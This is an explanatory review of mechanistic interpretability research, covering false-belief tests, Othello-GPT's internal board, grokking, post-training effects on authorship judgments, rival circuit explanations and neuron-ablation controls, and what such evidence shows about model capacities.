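In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested far more models but did not intervene on any of them. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David watches or while he is away. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with "David goes to get the wine from the". The versions also varied the order in which the two places were mentioned. There were 12 stories with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages.

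For each of 41 open-weight models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

The log odds should be positive if David was away and negative if he saw the move. In 14 models, they were reliably higher when he was away. This is a weaker requirement than answering correctly, since the log odds can shift in the right direction while the wrong place remains more probable. The best models got 74.5 percent of the passages right, compared with about 83 percent for people, and the average model got 56 percent. Larger models generally did better.

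Trott and colleagues asked how much of the human pattern a learner could pick up from language statistics, the regularities in how people use words. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of David's knowledge on people's answers. But both people and models chose the original place more often after "thinks", and the size of this effect in people was close to the average across models. A likely reason is that people often say "John thinks" when John may be wrong, so the verb itself suggests a false belief.

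This association gives a model another way to reach the right answer on a standard false-belief test. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that, across 17 models given the same passages, "thinks" improved accuracy when David was away but reduced it when he saw the move. Larger models did better on the false beliefs and worse on the true ones. A test with only false beliefs would have missed both drops in accuracy.

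In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) changed the last sentence to be about Marta, who moved the wine and must know where it is. OLMo 2 13B, one of the best of the 41 models, still tended to favor the garage after "Marta thinks", especially when David had been away, as if Marta shared his ignorance.

Trott and colleagues varied the verb independently of what David saw, so the verb cannot explain all of the results. The 14 models must also have responded to something else in the passages. They might represent what David knows, or they might associate phrases such as "while David is gone" with the original place. The behavioral results fit both explanations. Calling the cause "language statistics" does not help to choose between them, because a model that had learned to track beliefs from text would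 also have learned it from language statistics. The term describes where an ability came from, not how the model produces its answers.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, and identified a direction for "think" as a cause of the models' behavior on these passages. This supports the route through the verb but does not explain the response to David's knowledge. Steele and colleagues have already found a belief router in OLMo-2-7B, so researchers could look for an explanation by removing that router while the model processes the stories about David. If his presence or absence then no longer affected the answer but the verb still did, only the response to his knowledge would depend on the router.

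## When a model holds information but does not act on it

A successful probe, such as the one Steele and colleagues trained to distinguish belief from reality, can lead researchers to credit a model with a capacity it lacks. Researchers who see only a model's answers might make the opposite mistake and deny a capacity too quickly, because a model can fail a test even when its activations contain the information it needs to pass.

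### Reading and editing a game board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received the rules or a view of the board.

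On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded games opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorized games could not explain the result.

Beckmann and Queloz use a crow to illustrate the question of whether a model uses the information it holds. The crow hears board games through a window, cannot see the board, and starts calling out legal moves. Someone then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. To learn whether the crow relies on the seeds, someone would have to move one and see whether the crow's next call changes.

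Li and colleagues both probed the network and edited its activations. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong at every layer. A more powerful probe got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. They then adjusted the activations until the second probe's output changed for one chosen square. To test the effect, they compared the legal moves on the changed board with the same number of the network's most likely moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missing as a mistake. The edits reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so this is good evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

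The linear probes failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified about 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75 percent for probes trained on "black", "white" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading after every move. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change the network's representation of a square, and mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The results of the first linear probes alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the network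 had no accurate record of the board.

### How the network computes the board, and when it needs it

The network seems not to need the complete board for every move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first recovered all 64 squares. Late in a game almost every empty square is a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough to predict one. But editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions as intended, with mistakes falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding a legal move, and a score averaged over whole games doesn't distinguish them.

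In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network combines many rules about small parts of the board, instead of updating the board after each move as a person would. Its eight layers are too few for up to 60 updates in a row. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

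Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, patterns that make a particular move legal. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent and hardly affected other moves. They called their report interim and could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

In a follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then removed the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. Outside the center of the board, the move lost at least 99 percent of its probability in 7.7 percent of these positions, compared with 0.8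 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is selective but incomplete, and they infer that other mechanisms contribute.

These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. A network can use an internal board and still compute it with a large collection of local rules, much as the Llama models seem to do with sums. Whether the rules amount to tracking the board in general depends partly on the training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats success on Othello as a sign that language models learn the rules of a system rather than merely memorize patterns. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites contrary evidence from Vafa and colleagues, who tested an Othello model trained on championship games. They found that it could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after a different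 opening that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can make almost only legal moves, and a probe can read the board from its activations almost without error, while the network probably still relies on memorized statistics of move sequences. The championship network that Li and colleagues trained did slightly worse. Its preferred move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and their best probe got 9.4 percent of the squares wrong. The two openings are still an important test, because a network whose moves depend only on the board should treat identical boards alike, however the players reached them.

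### Memorized answers that mask a general method

A model can also contain a general mechanism and still fail. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, and it began to solve new sums only long after it had memorized its training pairs. The network had already formed a general method before this sudden improvement.

Identifying the five frequencies that the finished network uses to add by rotation let Nanda and colleagues look for the same mechanism earlier in training. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only those five frequencies, which leaves only the general mechanism. Excluded loss is its error when they remove those five, which leaves mainly the memorized answers. Both measures changed gradually before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

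"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides training into three phases: memorization, the formation of a general circuit, and cleanup. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters throughout training, removes the memorized answers during cleanup. Accuracy on new pairs of numbers jumps in this last phase.

Memorized answers can interfere with a general circuit. Suppose a network is given a pair of numbers it was not trained on. The general circuit adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but the material memorized for other pairs happens to add 5 to the score of a wrong answer, so the network gets the sum wrong. If weight decay reduces the 5 to 2, the network gets the sum right, although the general circuit has not changed.

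Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mechanistic interference, where a network has learned a mechanism for solving a kind of problem but a different process disrupts it. They compare it to a bilingual child who struggles in a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so a network can be competent before it scores well. They give two other reasons why a competent model may fail. The test may require an irrelevant skill, such as commenting on grammar when the aim is to check whether the model follows it, or it may allow the model too little computation.

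This matters for interpreting a failed test, because a model can score near chance either because it lacks a general mechanism or because interference overrides that mechanism. But researchers could use interference to excuse any failure if they did not have to demonstrate it. In the addition network, they could demonstrate it by removing the suspected interference and checking whether the error on new pairs fell. They knew which frequencies to keep because they had already analyzed the finished network. If a model never learns to pass the test, researchers have no finished version from which to learn what to look for.

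Millière and Rathkopf also suggest that a general circuit and a cruder one may keep interfering with each other after training ends. Their example is the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition, but later work disputes that these are separate methods, so the cleanup phase is the stronger evidence.

### Was this text written by an AI?

Post-training turns a language model that continues text (the base model) into an assistant. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns what it represents into an answer. The study compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families.

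The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. There were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Each text received the score

log P("AI") − log P("human")

averaged over both orders of the answer options. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The sensitivity of the answers is then

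d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1.35 means that the AI text scores higher in 83 percent of pairs. A general preference for the answer "human" lowers all scores equally and leaves d′ unchanged. A negative d′ therefore means that the model's preferences order the texts backwards.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. For Qwen3 8B on newspaper segments, the answers had a d′ of −0.36 before post-training and −1.01 afterwards. With identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average decrease across model families was 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). It was similar with two other prompt wordings, but only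 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three.

The probes may have detected little more than style, since a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 1.73 on the chats. Their success therefore does not establish that the models had information about who wrote the texts and answered otherwise. A probe trained on newspaper segments ordered the chats backwards in the models tested, so the same features can mark AI writing in one kind of text and human writing in another. The probes learned which features mattered from labeled examples, which the models did not have. When Laubrock put 16 labeled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 12 of 17 conditions.

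### Statements with "not"

The second task used 748 pairs of public statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One statement was "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Post-training mostly improved the answers on this task. The table gives d′ for the probes and the answers, and the highest possible value is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
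|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two permitted answers, so their low values are less certain.

Laubrock interprets the probes' perfect scores as evidence that the base models had already combined each fact with the "not". But every statement in this set is negative, so a probe could score perfectly by learning that a statement is false whenever the city and country belong together, even if the activations held no trace of the negation. This is a real possibility because Laubrock also found that probes trained on positive statements ordered the negative ones backwards in the base models of OLMo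 2 and Apertus (−1.28 and −1.43). After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, such probes ordered them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). Training one probe on both positive and negative statements would be a better test.

To argue that post-training changed how the models arrive at their answers, Laubrock relies more on interventions than on probes. In one intervention, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model while both processed the same prompt. At layer 16 of 32, copying only the positions after the statement raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, about the level of the fine-tuned models. The later layers of the base models could evidently produce right answers given suitable activations.

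In OLMo 2, however, fine-tuning changed how the model represents the statement itself. Copying the activations at the statement's own words at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement, whereas in Apertus this never transferred more than 23 percent. Laubrock accepts that the contrast between representing and reading out is not clear-cut in every case.

To test whether training could change a model's answers about authorship, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of news texts. With correct labels, d′ on the newspaper segments reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 for random labels. On the chats it fell to −0.58, although a probe could still separate the chats by authorship with a d′ of 1.32. The model's answers about individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained on news in the original base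 model. This suggests that the fine-tuned model used features the base model already represented, which led to correct answers for news and wrong ones for chats.

The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of the decline remains unknown. Laubrock cannot share the German texts, and the newspaper segments come from only 14 articles. Larger models may behave differently. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14 percent of its own chat messages AI-written. Yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69 to 90 percent of pairs, depending on the prompt. Its yes-or-no answers alone would therefore have understated its ability to tell the two apart.

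### Evidence for a claim and for a denial

Showing that a model has a capacity requires evidence that it uses the relevant information, such as a change in its answers when researchers edit that information. Researchers can deny the capacity only if they have evidence that the information is absent or that the model cannot use it. One failed probe is weak evidence of absence, because the model may encode the information in a form the probe cannot detect. To test whether the model can use the information, researchers can remove a competing process, supply activations from a model that succeeds, or add examples to the prompt. They can also train the model further, but a better score may then reflect a capacity that the training created.

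## One small network, many explanations that pass the tests

When an intervention changes a model's answer as one explanation predicts, a different explanation might predict the same change. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and check it against the usual tests. Almost every network had more than one explanation that passed, and many had thousands.

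### Circuit first or algorithm first

The networks computed logical functions of two true-or-false inputs. One was XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one input is true. An explanation had to state which logic gates (operations such as "and", "or" and "not") the network combined to reach its answer, and which neurons computed them.

Researchers search for such explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit that performs the task and work out what its parts compute, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Others propose an algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables, as Prakash and colleagues did for beliefs. Méloux and colleagues used both methods on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

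The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. It then gave each neuron every label that fitted its activations, such as "true when both inputs are true". The algorithm-first search took two candidate algorithms, tried every possible group of neurons as the location of each step, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent.

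| Search | What might have been unique | What Méloux and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| circuit first | the circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| circuit first | the interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| algorithm first | the algorithm | a perfect match for both candidates |
| algorithm first | the location of an algorithm | 159 perfect matches for the two candidates together |

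They then repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect leveled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

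### XOR worked by hand

XOR can be written as "at least one input is true, and not both" or as "not (both inputs are true or neither is)." The two formulas use different gates but always give the same output.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | At least one and not both | Both | Neither | Not (both or neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
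| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues list the full algorithm-first results for one XOR network, and both formulas match the same two neurons perfectly. The formulas disagree only mildly. "Neither" is the opposite of "at least one", and "both" is the opposite of "not both", so each neuron carries the same information under either formula. Of the 56 XOR formulas they tried, two others also matched, and these only repeat a step. The four formulas fit the network in 12 ways, all of which use the same neuron to represent whether both inputs are true.

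The circuit-first search produced a more serious conflict. In one circuit from this network, the activations of two neurons fall as more inputs become true. To describe such a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher must choose a cutoff above which it counts as "on", and each neuron has two suitable cutoffs. The neuron is on unless both inputs are true if the researcher picks the lower cutoff, but only when both are false if they pick the higher one.

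| True inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading 1: neuron 1 is "not both", neuron 2 is "neither" | Reading 2: neuron 1 is "neither", neuron 2 is "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| one | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under both readings, the output is true when "not both" is on and "neither" is off. The readings agree on every input but give the two neurons opposite roles.

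An interchange intervention would distinguish the two readings. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit with no true inputs but copies in neuron 1's activation from the run where both inputs are true. Under reading 1, "not both" is off, so the output should be false. Under reading 2, "neither" is off but "not both" is still on, so the output should be true. At most one reading can pass this test. The circuit-first search only required labels to fit the neurons' ordinary activations, so the enormous number of explanations it counted probably includes many that interventions would rule out. Some of the ambiguity also comes from treating each neuron as a gate with two values, although its activation differs depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are true.

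### Alignment maps that do the computation themselves

How informative an intervention is depends on the alignment map between the algorithm and the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that perfectly solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

The proof has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. The activations in every layer must still identify the input exactly, and for every possible output, each layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the conditions on activations.

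Adding three numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network first computes S = x + y, but it actually does something else. Its activations still identify x, y and z, so a complex enough map can calculate x + y from them, and the result will look like a value the network had stored. After the researcher replaces S, the map can convert the new value into an activation that the later layers turn into exactly the total the hypothesis predicts. Every swap then succeeds because the map has done the addition.

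Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had studied, was to compare two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the expected algorithm fell in the third layer of a small network, but with a flexible neural network as the map, it was almost perfect in every layer. The flexible map also reached over 80 percent IIA on an untrained network with random parameters.

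They then studied Pythia language models on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100 percent in models with random parameters. The maps also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

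In the main experiments, these maps worked on sentences outside their training set, but when the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test sentences was low. Testing on new names therefore excludes some false matches. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

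### What linear maps assume

A linear map can only select directions in the activations, so it cannot compute, for example, whether two names are the same. If a linear map finds a variable, the network has usually done most of the computation. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect IIA only late in training, roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. A flexible map had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

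Restricting the maps in this way assumes that the model encodes information linearly, in directions or flat subspaces of its activations. If a model stores a belief in some other form, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Allowing more complex maps avoids this problem but makes success less informative, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complex the maps should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with clearly non-linear representations, but no known case of a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model. The lack of known cases supports the linear assumption, although researchers who mostly search with linear tools would be unlikely to find exceptions.

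Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, copying the stored value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary rotations did not reliably produce this change, but a slightly more flexible linear map did.

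The match was misleading. The activations differed along one direction according to whether the sum involved a carry, while pushing them along a different direction changed the answer by 10. The map had connected these two directions, although the model apparently does not. When the researchers removed both, accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other components might have compensated, but removing Steele and colleagues' belief router had a far larger effect.

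With the same kind of map, the researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb, although English verbs do not agree with their subjects in gender. They also proved that linear maps can always create such features when one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A stricter version of the theorem covers rotations.

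### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations in pretrained language models, mainly GPT-2 small. Each circuit is a set of connections between components such as attention heads and MLP layers. To test a circuit, they set all other connections to zero and checked whether the model could still perform the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

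For indirect object identification, the two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both got every item right, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in at least one of the circuits. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across nine sets of test items, the overlap ranged from 4.1 to 11 percent. Without the penalty, searches that differed only in their random starting point gave overlaps of 18.5 to 26.4 percent.

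The circuits shared far more components, with overlaps of 49 to 93 percent. Some overlap was inevitable because each circuit used more than half of all components, but the circuits differ mainly in how they connect these components. The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 6.4 to 34 percent.

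Twenty circuits for the name task had only 11 connections in common. A chain of three of these connections solved 86.7 percent of the items by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rival circuits exist. The theorem assumes that each connection adds a certain amount to the score of each possible answer. A circuit's effect is then a sum, and different sets of numbers can have the same or nearly the same sum, as 3 + 8 and 5 + 6 do. If there are many more possible circuits than distinguishable effects, some circuits must have nearly the same effect. If the number of possible circuits is large enough, two circuits with nearly the same effect must also share few connections.

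The theorem assumes that these contributions add up almost linearly, and it leaves out the model's normalization steps. It also assumes that removing the other connections changes the answer scores by less than half the top answer's lead, which is enough by itself to guarantee that the circuits give the model's answers. Finally, it requires more possible circuits than distinguishable effects. In the proof's simplified count, GPT-2 small has only 156 connections and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The proof allows for at least 2ᴰ distinguishable effects, where D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of answer scores per prompt. With two scores per prompt, D reaches 156 at 78 prompts, so the guarantee no longer applies by then. The case for rival circuits in GPT-2 therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

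Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-160M. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that pretrained models can also have alternative groups of neurons, more often when a model has low confidence in its answer.

### Which rivals matter for a capacity claim

If several explanations can pass the same tests, there is a weaker argument that finding a model's mechanism makes a list of alternative routes unnecessary. Researchers still have to rule out any explanation that passes the tests but implies that the model lacks the capacity. Fewer explanations should remain than after behavioral tests alone, because each has to predict the results of the interventions as well as the answers. Word association, for example, could explain some of Llama's correct answers about Bob and Carla, but not the effects of the swaps.

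Many rival explanations differ only in where a computation happens. If two groups of attention heads can each retrieve what Bob believes, a researcher who picks the wrong group is wrong about the model's wiring but not about whether the model tracks beliefs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares circuits using more abstract descriptions of what they represent.

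In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differently wired circuits compute different things. They gave five Pythia models sequences of random words in which the opening words reappeared later, and the models had to supply the word that followed them the first time. They extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with only one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections found with most kinds of words recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

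Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue, and these tests distinguished the two mechanisms. However, the study did not search for circuits that overlapped as little as possible, and it could have missed differences between word positions or within a component. Chen and colleagues compared how their circuits were wired, not which algorithms they implemented, so those circuits could also be versions of one algorithm.

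Other rival explanations involve different algorithms but agree on every prediction that matters. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use either explanation. For a capacity claim, the explanations also have to agree on inputs that nobody has tested. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. But two explanations of how a model answers a few hundred belief stories might agree on all of them and still differ on a longer story or one with more characters.

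Researchers can rule out more rival explanations by combining criteria. The interchange intervention on the XOR circuit would eliminate at least one explanation that fits all the circuit's ordinary activations, and requiring GPT-2's circuits to match the full output made them more alike. Testing with new names exposed some of the overly flexible maps, and removing the supposed carry showed that Llama hardly needs it. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation in several such ways, but doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more component.

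Combining criteria only helps choose among explanations someone has proposed. For XOR, a computer could list all 56 formulas up to a certain length. There is no comparable list of the ways a language model might answer a question about what Bob believes.

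## When changing a group of neurons changes the answer

Without a complete list of possible explanations, researchers often support one with a single intervention that has a striking effect. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are readable. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*, in which Scar kills the father of the main character, Simba. With 18 neurons removed, the model answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 24 percent. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" is 91 percent.

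The answer "Simba" has at least two possible explanations. The model may first find Simba and then his father's killer, with the 18 neurons carrying out the second step. Or it may have memorized "Scar" as the killer in *The Lion King*, in which case it might fall back on "Simba", probably the name most closely tied to the film, once that memory was damaged. The comparison with random neurons shows that these 18 matter more than most, but not what they contribute, whether all of them are necessary, or whether another group would do as well.

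Researchers also disagree about how much so few neurons can explain. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles and estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of poles have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

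Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John of the Bible's fourth Gospel. Switching this neuron off might affect an answer about the Bible, although the neuron contributes only a name.

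### Neurons that matter but carry nothing about the question

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's own 18 neurons. The effect of an intervention is the change it makes to the margin

m = logit(right answer) − logit(alternative)

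If "Scar" has a logit of 20 and "Simba" has a logit of 16, the margin is 4. Lowering the margin by 100 percent makes the two logits equal, and lowering it further gives "Simba" the higher logit.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options (e.g. "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm"). Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin between the options by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the subsets with the largest effects for one wording of a question also had the largest effects for other wordings. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent. A researcher could easily have presented these neurons as where the model stores its knowledge of capitals.

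Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions instead of zeros, and the margin hardly changed. This was true even when the other question had a different correct letter, so the neurons seem to carry neither the city nor the letter. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53, so zeroing changed them far more than swapping did. The model apparently needs this constant signal to answer, but the signal contains nothing about Paris. Zeroing neurons can therefore stop a model from answering even if those neurons don't compute the answer.

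The swap is a content-matched control, which replaces the neurons' values with values from inputs of the same kind but with different content. It can expose a problem that a comparison with random neurons cannot, because that comparison tests only whether the choice of neurons matters. The problem is less serious for the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues set to zero. They had selected those neurons by patching in activations from other arithmetic problems, so the neurons' values must have varied with the numbers or the operator.

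### From Scar to Simba with four neurons

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Three small models answered nearly all the individual steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. "Simba" is therefore the error to expect from a model whose second step fails for any reason.

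For each question that a model could solve, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step (e.g. "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, the model then preferred the answer to that first step.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
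| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that changed it, across questions | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Smallest subset for the Lion King question | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing the answer never required all 12 neurons. The separate subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. The pattern is plausible, though, because many different small changes can overturn a narrow lead. The number of neurons needed to change an answer therefore means little unless the researcher also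 reports the margin.

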